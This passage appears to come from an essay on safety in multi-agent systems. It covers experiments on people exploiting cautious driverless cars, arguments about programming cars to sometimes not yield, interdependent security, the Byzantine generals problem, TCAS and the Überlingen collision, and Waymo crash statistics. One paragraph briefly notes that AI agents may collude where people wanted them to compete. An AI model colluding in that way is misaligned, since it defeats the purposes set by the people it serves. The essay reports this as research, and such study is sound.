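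In Type C, the others' aggression raises the risk by about a quarter. To prevent it, the machine would have to yield in fewer than 1.4% of encounters. This would lower the risk only from 0.000730 to 0.000728, a gain the longer version of the paper describes as negligible. So yielding less often makes a meaningful difference to safety in only one of the four types, and a designer would have to measure a real junction to know its type.

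Caution is also the safer response to an aggressive driver in every row of the table, by 22% to 51%. Even in Type A, a machine that always yields faces a risk of at most 0.00109, whatever people do, while one that yields 74% of the time faces 0.00119 if everyone is aggressive. The guarantee of the first view therefore still holds. As people learn to take advantage of a cautious machine, its risk moves towards the worst case but never beyond it, so its caution is sufficient if 0.00109 is below the limit.

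The case for yielding less also depends on how many people would take advantage. If more than 74% of people stayed cautious around a machine that always yields, out of habit or good manners, its risk in Type A would be below 0.00086, and it would be the safer machine. All of these risks are of vehicles crashing on gravel, and the simulation doesn't include collisions between the two vehicles, which are what most people would worry about at a stop sign.

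### A bully on a one-lane bridge

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether people take advantage of a cautious car, and whether the car can stop them. They recruited 55 people online to each play 20 rounds of a driving game. In every round, the player's car and a computer-controlled car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

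For 18 of the players, the computer's car was always cautious. It waited when the player had the right of way, and even when it had the right of way, it backed off the bridge if the player drove on. For the other 37, the car was just as cautious until the player bullied it. While being bullied, it sounded its horn, and in the next round it took the bridge first and crossed slowly, holding the player up for 18 seconds. If the player then behaved, the car became cautious again.

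The design of the punishment comes from game theory. In a *Stackelberg* game, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it, as human drivers respond to a manufacturer in the model of Di and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues define a *Stackelberg punishment* as the strategy that is best for the leader among those that hold the follower's payoff to a cap, θ:

maximise V_leader(s, b(s)) subject to V_follower(s, b(s)) ≤ θ

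where s is the leader's strategy and b(s) is the follower's best response to it. Without the cap, the best strategy on the bridge was for the car to bully the human every time. The harshest possible punishment was to block the bridge for ever. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at two cents, which produced the 18-second delay. In the simplified game they used for the calculation, crossing first was worth about two cents more than crossing second, and a punishment cost the player eight to ten cents in the following round.

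Of the 55 players, 47 bullied the car at least once. Of these 47, all 16 who faced the always-cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the car that retaliated. Most of these 17 stopped after a few punishments. Only 32% of players in the cautious group called their own driving fair, compared with 73% in the group that faced the retaliating car, which means that many who took advantage of the cautious car knew they were being unfair.

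The difference between the groups is too large to be due to chance, but the horn may explain some of it, because only the retaliating car honked to signal that it had been bullied. Players also had money at stake and nothing to fear, since the cautious car always backed away in time. The experiment is good evidence that people take advantage of a car when doing so pays and carries no risk to them, but it doesn't measure whether this put anyone in more danger.

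It would also be hard to copy on a real road. In the game, the car met the same player again a minute later. A real car that was cut off would usually meet a stranger next, and punishing that stranger would be unfair and would teach the culprit nothing. Recognising offenders by their number plates would solve this, but the fleet would have to keep records on everyone it meets. The method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't need these records, because the machine reacts to how people in general behave.

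### Chicken with a real vehicle

Pedestrians have even more reason to push ahead of a car that always stops, since they can step in front of it at any moment. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) connect this with the freezing robot problem. They propose that the vehicle should sometimes not give way, and tried this with a real vehicle and real pedestrians.

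Their model, *Sequential Chicken*, divides the paths of the pedestrian and the vehicle into boxes that lead to the point where the paths cross. On each turn, both simultaneously choose whether to move slowly (one box) or fast (two boxes). If they reach the crossing point together, each incurs a penalty, U. Otherwise they lose only time. The penalty and the lost time are both measured in seconds, so U is the delay a person would accept to avoid reaching the crossing point together.

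With the vehicle y boxes away and the pedestrian x, the value of the game to each of them is the value of a two-by-two game:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| Vehicle fast | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each entry is the value of a game that starts closer to the crossing point, so a computer can start at that point and work backwards. The solution is a Nash equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. Their chance of yielding on any one turn rises towards one half as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither yields. As soon as only one side yields, the contest ends and the other side goes first.

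In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small self-driving vehicle that used this model to choose its speed. Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, much slower than walking pace. To match it, pedestrians had to put one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their normal speed. A passenger held down a switch that cut the power when released.

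The two sides were on course to meet in 572 of the recorded moments, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of these. As the model predicts, pedestrians almost never yielded more than four metres from the crossing point and nearly always yielded before reaching it. In the last metre they yielded more than the model predicts, though few got that far without yielding.

The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a penalty of three seconds, meaning that they acted as though meeting the vehicle at the crossing point was about as bad as waiting three seconds. Soni and Fox had set the vehicle's own penalty at 100 seconds, and they would expect the penalty for people in real traffic to be in the millions. The pedestrians' penalty was probably so low because nobody was in danger. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and everyone knew that the passenger could stop it. The passenger made three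 emergency stops, and in all three cases the pedestrian admitted to testing the passenger on purpose and being bolder than they would otherwise have been.

So the experiment supports the general shape of the model, in which people grow more likely to yield as they get closer, but it can't show how they would treat a car that could injure them. It also didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison, so it doesn't show that the occasional refusal made people more careful.

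### Threats that nobody should carry out

In a simplified version of the game with a single turn, suppose a pedestrian loses two seconds by waiting for the car. Stepping out is the better choice unless the chance that the car keeps going, multiplied by the harm of being hit (measured in seconds), is more than two seconds. If the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds, the car only has to keep going slightly more than twice in a million times for the threat to work.

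That is a tiny risk, but a designer would have to build it in deliberately. The threat works only if the car sometimes keeps going when it could have stopped. If a million people stepped out anyway, it would hit two of them. Many of the people who stepped out would be people no threat can deter, such as small children, drunks, and people who haven't seen the car. Most of the injuries would fall on them, because the threat would deter people who weigh up the odds.

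It would also break the fifth rule of RSS, which requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. It is hard to see how such a car could meet the UN's standard of a competent and careful human driver. Cooper and colleagues rule out unsafe punishments, such as ramming the other car. Soni and Fox point out that, by law, a vehicle in an experiment like theirs must never hit anyone.

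Human drivers arguably make this threat already, without meaning to. Few people walk out in front of ordinary traffic, because the driver might be looking at a phone. The difference is that a manufacturer intends what it programs a car to do, including not stopping, whereas a driver who fails to stop has made a mistake.

A better reply is that the penalty can be milder than an injury. If a car passing uncomfortably close feels as bad to a pedestrian as waiting four seconds, the car can deter the pedestrian by passing that close just over half the time, without hurting anyone. Soni and Fox think their pedestrians may have been avoiding this discomfort, which would help to explain why the fitted penalty was so small. The 18-second delay on the bridge works the same way.

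Both substitutes have limits. A car that blocks a bridge also holds up everyone behind the offender. Coming close to people is harmless only at very low speed. The 0.4 metres per second that passive safety allowed with a person one metre away might suit a delivery robot on a pavement, but a car in traffic that invades somebody's personal space endangers them.

A car can also give people less to gain from pushing in, without threatening them. The driver in Austin goes first partly because Waymos wait so long at stop signs. A car that set off promptly on its turn, but could still stop for anyone who went anyway, would give her less chance to go first. This kind of assertiveness doesn't reduce the car's ability to avoid a crash, so it seems the best place to start.

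### What people do around real driverless cars

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people who had been told they were playing a game or taking part in an experiment. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked at ordinary traffic. They searched 25,906 short scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and found 706 cases where a human driver cut in front of the Waymo and 3,172 where a human driver cut in front of another human driver nearby.

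| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median slowing afterwards by the car behind | 2.4 km/h | 1.4 km/h |

Drivers who cut in typically left the Waymo two metres less room than they left other cars. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cars travelling at similar speeds (7.51 metres for the Waymo and 9.25 for other cars). Gaps under five metres, the most dangerous, were rarer in front of the Waymo, though. The cars that cut in front of the Waymo were going a median of 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those that cut in front of other cars. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers expected the Waymo to give way. But a car that cuts in while going faster is pulling away from the one behind, which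 makes a short gap less risky.

Drivers may have taken advantage of the Waymo, or they may have judged, correctly, that it would brake smoothly and that a shorter gap was safe enough. Alhuraish and colleagues accept that their data can't separate these explanations. They add that the Waymo's long following distance may account for some of the difference. The recordings come from a dataset that Waymo's researchers described in 2021, so they can't show how drivers behave after years of sharing the road with driverless taxis.

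Pedestrians may instead be more cautious around a self-driving car. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, studied 411 close encounters between pedestrians and a self-driving test car in six American cities, and 2,404 with human-driven cars. People walked more slowly near the test car, at 1.08 metres per second instead of 1.28, and reacted sooner to its movements. The car carried conspicuous sensors, so they may have recognised it and been wary. Pu and colleagues also report fewer conflicts and more yielding by pedestrians around the test car, but those figures come from simulated pedestrians that they trained on the recordings, so they are weaker evidence than the walking speeds.

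When asked, people tend to say they would take advantage of an automated vehicle. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human driver. Experiments with actual vehicles have had mixed results. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites one study that found no difference in how pedestrians behaved, and another from 2016 in which most people stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that seemed to have no driver, but were more careful when it drove aggressively.

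In one of the field tests in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, people drove differently around an automated car only when they could recognise it as automated. Making driverless cars look like any other car might therefore be a simple way to stop others taking advantage of them. But it would also remove the wariness that may have slowed the pedestrians near the test car, and people could still recognise an unusually timid car by the way it drove.

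The way an automated car drives does seem to affect how people drive around it. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator accelerated differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to what they did. Drivers don't all change in the same direction, however, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' model they do. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), 13 drivers described how they had reacted to a change in the behaviour of the vehicles around them. Five had taken the initiative and seven had become more conservative, including one who let the automated cars go ahead because they seemed aggressive.

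The model's other main assumption, that people learn from repeated encounters, has better support. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) describes tests with a simulated autonomous car that tried to get people to slow down. Over repeated encounters, people in an online study passed the car more often on a highway and at an intersection, though the increase was not clear at a roundabout. In a separate in-person study of 30 people, drivers also got further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. Zhang and colleagues' method also relies on influencing people, who may learn to get round it too.

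In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), riders in China complain that cautious driving makes it easier for other drivers to cut off their taxi. One says that drivers in Wuhan don't always give way, so the taxi keeps having to brake sharply. If that is common, a driver who wasn't taking advantage of anyone could hit the taxi from behind.

Waymo's cars have since become less deferential. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) writes that they used to wait for the other driver whenever two cars reached a stop sign together, but now take priority more often. This is close to the change Zhang and colleagues recommend for stop signs, and it can be used to test their model. If people take advantage of a car because it yields, drivers should now be leaving Waymos more room when they cut in than they did in the recordings Alhuraish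 and colleagues used.

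## The fifth view: safety belongs to the whole system

In the fifth view, safety is a property of the whole system, which consists of the agents and the roads, rules and messages that connect them, so nobody can establish it by examining the agents one at a time. For example, a driverless car that takes its turn more often at stop signs is safer only if other drivers respond by giving way. The same software could therefore make junctions safer in one city and more dangerous in another.

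### Careful agents that don't fit together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this case at length for AI agents and describes three ways a group of them can fail. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result when another was possible that would have been better for all of them. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

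Miscoordination can happen even when every agent is careful. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, as long as everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, to follow the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in only 2 of 40. The researchers created this conflict deliberately, and a real manufacturer would teach its cars the local rule. But neither copy was careless, and following its own rule more strictly would have made failure more likely.

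Hammond and colleagues connect this with a difference between kinds of game. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. A designer can therefore perfect a chess program without knowing who it will play. Traffic isn't this kind of game. At the crossing, a driver who follows the equilibrium in which they go first has no protection from a driver who also expects to go.

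They also warn that copies of the same system can fail together. This matters for planners that assume at most one neighbouring car will misbehave at a time. Independent failures rarely coincide, but if four neighbouring cars share a software flaw that makes them fail once in 1,000 moments, all four fail together that often.

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and came to a similar view of software agents. They concluded that feedback loops, coordination failures and errors passed from one agent to the next can cause harm even when no single agent is at fault. They want companies to test agents together, including agents that have already passed safety tests alone. They said methods for joint testing are less developed than most other safety practices for agents.

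### A bomb in another airline's luggage

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. It was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it. An airline can screen every bag its own passengers check in and still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem with two identical airlines that each decide whether to pay c to screen their own passengers' checked bags. An airline that doesn't screen has a chance p of losing a plane to one of these bags, and a chance q of passing a bomb to the other airline, which has no time to check transferred bags. A loss costs L, and a second bomb doesn't add to it. The table gives an airline's expected cost.

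| | Other airline screens | Other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | c | c + qL |
| Airline doesn't | pL | pL + (1 − p)qL |

(The factor 1 − p is there because a transferred bomb matters only if one of the airline's own bags hasn't already caused the loss.)

1. If the other airline screens, screening pays when c is less than pL.
2. If the other airline doesn't, screening pays when c + qL is less than pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q).

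The second limit is lower because screening buys less. With probability q, the airline would have suffered the loss anyway.

Kunreuther and Heal use deliberately large numbers: p is 0.2, q is 0.1, L is 1,000 and c is 185. The two limits are then 200 and 180, and c falls between them. If the other airline screens, screening costs 185 and not screening costs 200, so the airline screens. If the other airline doesn't, screening costs 285 and not screening costs 280, so it doesn't. There are two Nash equilibria. Either both airlines screen and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. In the second, an airline can't reduce its expected loss by screening alone.

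With more agents, the result depends on what spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so adding airlines spreads the danger over more targets. A computer virus copies itself, so every unprotected machine on a network is a threat to all the others. If none of the other agents protect themselves, protection pays only when it costs less than pL(1 − q/(n − 1))^(n−1) for each of n airlines, or pL(1 − q)^(n−1) for each of n computers. With the same p, q and L, the limits are:

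| Number of agents | Airlines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

On the network of 50 unprotected computers, the owner of one machine has almost no reason to protect it, since there is a 99% chance that another machine will infect it anyway.

The dependence is partly due to the cost of avoiding it, as it was for the railway and the flax. Kunreuther and Heal note that one airline, El Al, did screen the bags transferred to it. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (2015) studies this kind of protection, which blocks both an agent's own failures and those that spread from others. With it, there is only one equilibrium, but agents still spend less than would be best for the group because each ignores the benefit to the others.

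Kunreuther and Heal also treat p and q as fixed, which suits accidents better than terrorism. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) adds an attacker who responds to the defences, so the equilibrium determines the chance of an attack. An airline that screens could then lead the attacker to target one that doesn't, and the bomb might still reach the first airline in a transferred bag.

### Two safe agents and a forbidden outcome

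In the airline model, at least one party has been lax. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can be safe separately but unsafe together. The proof needs only three capabilities (a, b and a forbidden one, f) and one rule: having both a and b makes f possible. In an invented example, a is reading a hospital's patient records, b is sending email outside the hospital, and f is leaking the records.

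1. The first agent has only a. The rule doesn't apply, so it can't reach f.
2. The second agent has only b, so it can't reach f either.
3. Together they have a and b, the rule applies, and they can reach f.

The "and" in the rule is essential. If every rule required just one capability, two agents could reach f together only if one of them could reach it alone.

This small result proves that dangerous combinations can exist but doesn't show how common they are. Spera acknowledges that the example is deliberately minimal and that logicians and security engineers have long known of such effects. Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which software used several tools, and found that 42.6% included a step needing two or more capabilities at once. But these were ordinary dependencies between tools, so the figure doesn't measure how often safe agents combine to cause harm.

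Spera's conclusion that better components can't fix the problem goes too far, because Spera assumes that agents pool whatever they have. If the first agent never passes patient records to anyone, the second can't leak them. The theorem does show that it's a mistake to test an agent alone and then declare it safe among others. Worst-case planning avoids that mistake because it tests the agent against everything others might do, including passing on whatever they receive.

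An auditor who controls the whole system can check it directly by listing all the agents' capabilities together, applying the rules until no new capabilities appear, and looking for any that are forbidden. Spera shows that a computer can do this quickly even for large systems. Writing down all the rules is harder, because they will leave out any combination that nobody has thought of.

### Agreement among liars

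Engineers often protect a critical computer by running several copies and taking a majority vote. This works only if the healthy copies start from the same data, but a faulty sensor can send different data to each. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) restates this problem as a story. A commanding general sends several lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor who lies. All the loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one the commander sent.

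With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible:

1. Suppose a loyal commander orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must obey the commander and attack.
2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second honestly reports the order to retreat. The first lieutenant has heard exactly the same messages as before, so must attack again.
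3. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the commander and retreat. Two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what the commander's order was, and all follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander lied, all three lieutenants hold the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, such as seven for two traitors, so fewer than a third of the generals can be traitors. The limit is the same even if the generals need only attack within ten minutes of each other.

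Signatures remove the limit if nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed order. A lieutenant who receives "attack" can then show the signed order to the others. If the commander signs two different orders, the loyal lieutenants see both, learn that the commander is a traitor, and apply the same rule to decide what to do. This works with any number of traitors, as long as messages between loyal generals arrive and a general can tell when a message is missing.

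The first lieutenant in the impossible case made no mistake, and what would have helped was more loyal colleagues or a system of signatures rather than more care. But the theorem is about agreement, and agents don't always need to agree to be safe. Two cars that both stop at a crossing are safe even if each driver thinks the other has priority. The theorem matters most when acting differently from the others is dangerous.

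### A duty to preserve other cars' ways out

A signature protects anyone only if everybody can check it. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that the designers of a system of AI agents can choose arrangements like this, such as who may send messages to whom, what each agent can see, and who acts first. They want designers to treat these choices as part of safety, alongside the training of each model.

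*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) did this for driverless cars on a simulated grid of streets. Each car keeps a *backup plan*, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. This resembles passive safety, but a car must also not make a move that would prevent another car from carrying out its backup plan.

At each time step, the cars proceed as follows:

1. Cars choose in order of position, with those in front going first.
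2. Each car picks the move it would like to make and tells the cars near it.
3. If a lane change conflicts with another car's move, the car that has gone longest without making progress wins, and a car that has to give way brakes.
4. The winner changes lane only if this leaves every car with a safe way to stop.

The safety proof is by induction. At the start, every car can stop safely. Each move avoids a collision and leaves every car able to stop safely, so the same is true at every later step. The proof has the same form as the RSS theorem that nobody crashes if everyone complies.

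One car that breaks the rules can undo another car's safety guarantee. In the simulation, cars move up to three squares per step and can reduce that by at most one each step, so a car at full speed needs three more squares to stop. If another car swerves into its lane two squares ahead and stops, the first car's backup plan ends in a crash, although the plan was safe a moment earlier and the first car has done nothing differently.

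The rules also resolve standoffs that caution alone can't, as when two maximin drivers each wait for the other. The car that has waited longer goes first. A car that yields gains priority as it waits, so others can't exploit it indefinitely, as drivers may exploit a robotaxi that always yields.

Cai and colleagues also prove that every car eventually reaches its destination, but only in sparse traffic. In denser traffic, cars can get stuck in a ring, each waiting for the next to move. In 100 simulations on each of three maps, no cars collided, and between 36% and 77% had arrived within 250 steps, depending on the map. The proofs assume perfect communication and traffic lights at every junction. They also leave out pedestrians and cyclists, who haven't agreed to preserve anyone's backup plan.

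### Two aircraft and two sets of instructions

Airliners have used joint rules of this kind for decades. Most carry a traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS II. About once a second, it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply with details such as altitude. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS first warns the pilots and then, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, tells them to climb or descend.

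If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio. Once one unit selects a climb, the other must select a descent. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its selection. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it works because every unit uses the same rule.

The protection is weaker when the other aircraft has less equipment.

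| Other aircraft has | Equipped crew receives | Other crew receives |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Instruction to climb or descend | The opposite instruction |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Instruction to climb or descend | Nothing |
| Transponder that doesn't | Warning only | Nothing |
| No working transponder | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the instruction comes 25 seconds before the closest point, and the pilots take 5 seconds to react and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. Each aircraft that follows its instruction moves about 500 feet. If both started at the same height, they pass 1,000 feet apart vertically. If only one has TCAS and the other flies level, they pass 500 feet apart, so the equipped aircraft's action still helps a great deal. But if the other aircraft moves in the same direction at the same rate, there is no vertical gap between them.

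That is close to what happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were both at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew also descended, following the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions and repeated his order. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people on board, many of them children.

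By then, the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet. If the Boeing had ignored its instruction and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. The Boeing's crew did what TCAS required, and this put them in the Tupolev's path. No height would have been safe against everything the Tupolev might have done, since it could also have climbed or stayed level. TCAS makes one choice safe by specifying what the other crew should do, and it fails badly if that crew does the opposite.

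German investigators found that the rules on what to do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules changed in 2003 to make clear that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, which makes the other crew more predictable. A later version of the software is also better at reversing its instruction if the other aircraft moves the wrong way, so each aircraft depends less on the other crew.

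### Acting before there are joint rules

Advocates of individual caution can accept all of this and still object to the conclusion. In the airline example, when one airline screened and its neighbour didn't, screening still cut the airline's own chance of a loss from 28% to 10%, and its neighbour's from 28% to 20%. The airline spent 185 to reduce its expected losses by 180, while the neighbour's fell by 80 without it paying anything. A regulator could make screening worthwhile for the airline with a fine of slightly more than 5 for not screening.

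Planning for the worst can leave a group better off than equilibrium play. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a game in which each player's spending on protection also helps the other. At equilibrium, each spends less because the other is spending too. A maximin player assumes the other will do nothing, and so spends more. When protection is worth half the model's cost factor, equilibrium players each provide a third of full protection and maximin players each provide half. Maximin play cuts the chance that both players' protection fails from 44% to 25%, and leaves both better off even after paying for the extra protection. When protection is worth more than about 78% of the cost factor, maximin players do worse than equilibrium players, because each prepares to cope alone and together they spend too much.

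Joint rules also tend to come late. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir argues that making single AI agents safe would still leave many problems between them, but admits that people mostly set up joint institutions after the harm, as they did with nuclear treaties after the Second World War. Aviation followed this pattern. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, and the rules still weren't clear when the Überlingen aircraft collided 17 months later.

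Until joint rules exist, what an agent's owner can do depends on who controls the other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, distinguish three situations. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can set the rules itself. Organisations that share a platform can agree on rules, but none can impose them alone. On the open internet, an agent may deal with unknown parties under no common authority. Reid and colleagues want organisations to recognise the limits of their control and consider them when deciding whether to deploy an agent at all. They also describe single agents as the building blocks of these systems, and say that making a single agent safe is itself an unsolved problem.

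An agent's owner can also refuse to deal with careless partners. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline that screens its bags could publicly refuse transfers from airlines that don't. This would protect its own planes, and the others would have to start screening or risk losing passengers. If enough of them started screening, the rest would find it worthwhile to do the same.

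## How much can a careful car prevent when other drivers err?

A driverless car has to share the road with whoever is on it. Waymo's robotaxis have done so for long enough to show which crashes a careful car avoids and which it doesn't. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault, while its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer.

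### The drivers in the comparison

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% of them are not reported to police. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human figure for crashes that set off an airbag, and its cars had 82% fewer of those than the benchmark.

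The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk drivers, who can't be separated out because nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive drunk. The 82% is therefore relative to ordinary traffic, and a sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.

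Driverless cars also often travel with nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent analysis of the crash reports that US regulators require from every operator, measured the share of the more serious crashes that injured anyone. It was 28% for all driverless cars, 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, and 66% for human drivers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers. Airbag counts mostly avoid this problem, because a Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in it.

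Waymo's figures come from the company itself, though anyone can recompute them from public data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and excluded any incident too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had.

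The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27, using the whole urban area, including Oakland, and making no correction for unreported crashes. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, a reduction of 90% from the first benchmark but less than 50% from the second.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so neither comparison measures how often their cars crash.

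### Which crashes disappeared

The table gives Waymo's injury crashes by type, with the number it would expect from human drivers.

| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
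| Secondary (after another crash) | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes are about a sixth of the expected crashes but nearly half of those that still happened. Waymo compares only the head-on crashes that set off an airbag. It expected 13 and had 9, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in six.

Waymo's cars avoided some of these crashes by not running red lights or drifting off the road as human drivers do. We can also estimate how many crashes started by other people they avoided. The *initiator* of a conflict is the road user whose unexpected act starts it, and the *responder* is the one who has to react. If each two-vehicle crash has one of each, human drivers are responders in half of the crashes they are in, which would be about 202 of the 404 intersection crashes. Waymo had only 15 in total, so even if other drivers started all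 of them, more than nine-tenths of the expected responder crashes did not happen.

The same calculation gives a very different answer for front-to-rear crashes. In each, one vehicle strikes another, so human drivers would have been struck in about 85 of the 169. In Jang's data, which cover all operators, driverless cars were struck from behind about eight times as often as they ran into the back of something. If that ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, its cars were struck in about 78 of them, hardly fewer than 85. Nearly all of the improvement would then have come from Waymo's cars running into other vehicles less often.

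Teoh and colleagues counted rear-end crashes separately according to whether Waymo's car was the striking or the struck vehicle. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they ran into the back of human-driven ones, but this estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and the true figure could be anything from 65% less often to 3% more often.

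They also judged who had mainly contributed to each crash. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance and, by the halving rule, would have been responders in about 85 of them. Waymo had 54 crashes in which it wasn't the main contributor, over a third fewer than human drivers. It was the main contributor in at most 10, over 90% fewer than the roughly 115 for human drivers.

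Teoh and colleagues found that T-bone and angle crashes fell by 61%, well short of Waymo's 96% for intersections. By this measure, a careful car seems able to prevent much less of the harm that other drivers start than the intersection figures suggest. But Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries, sorted crashes differently and used a different benchmark. Part of the gap may still be real, if braking early prevents injuries in some crashes without preventing the crashes themselves.

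### Time and room to act

At an intersection, the danger usually comes from the front or the side, and a car that sees it early can slow down or wait. Jang found that when two vehicles on crossing roads collided, the driverless car had already stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human drivers in the same position. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. In these cases the driverless car had time to stop, but the crash still happened.

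A car waiting at a red light can do much less about the driver behind. Suppose a driver is approaching at 50 km/h, and two seconds before impact the waiting car's software predicts that the driver won't stop. If the car sets off half a second later at 3 metres per second squared, the impact speed falls to about 30 km/h. But this requires more than 5 metres of empty road, and at a red light another car or a pedestrian may be in that space.

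Head-on crashes leave little time to react because the two cars' speeds add up. The careful car can brake to a stop and still get hit, as in the RSS example of the wrong-way driver, so it also needs room to steer out of the way.

### In the place of the people who crashed

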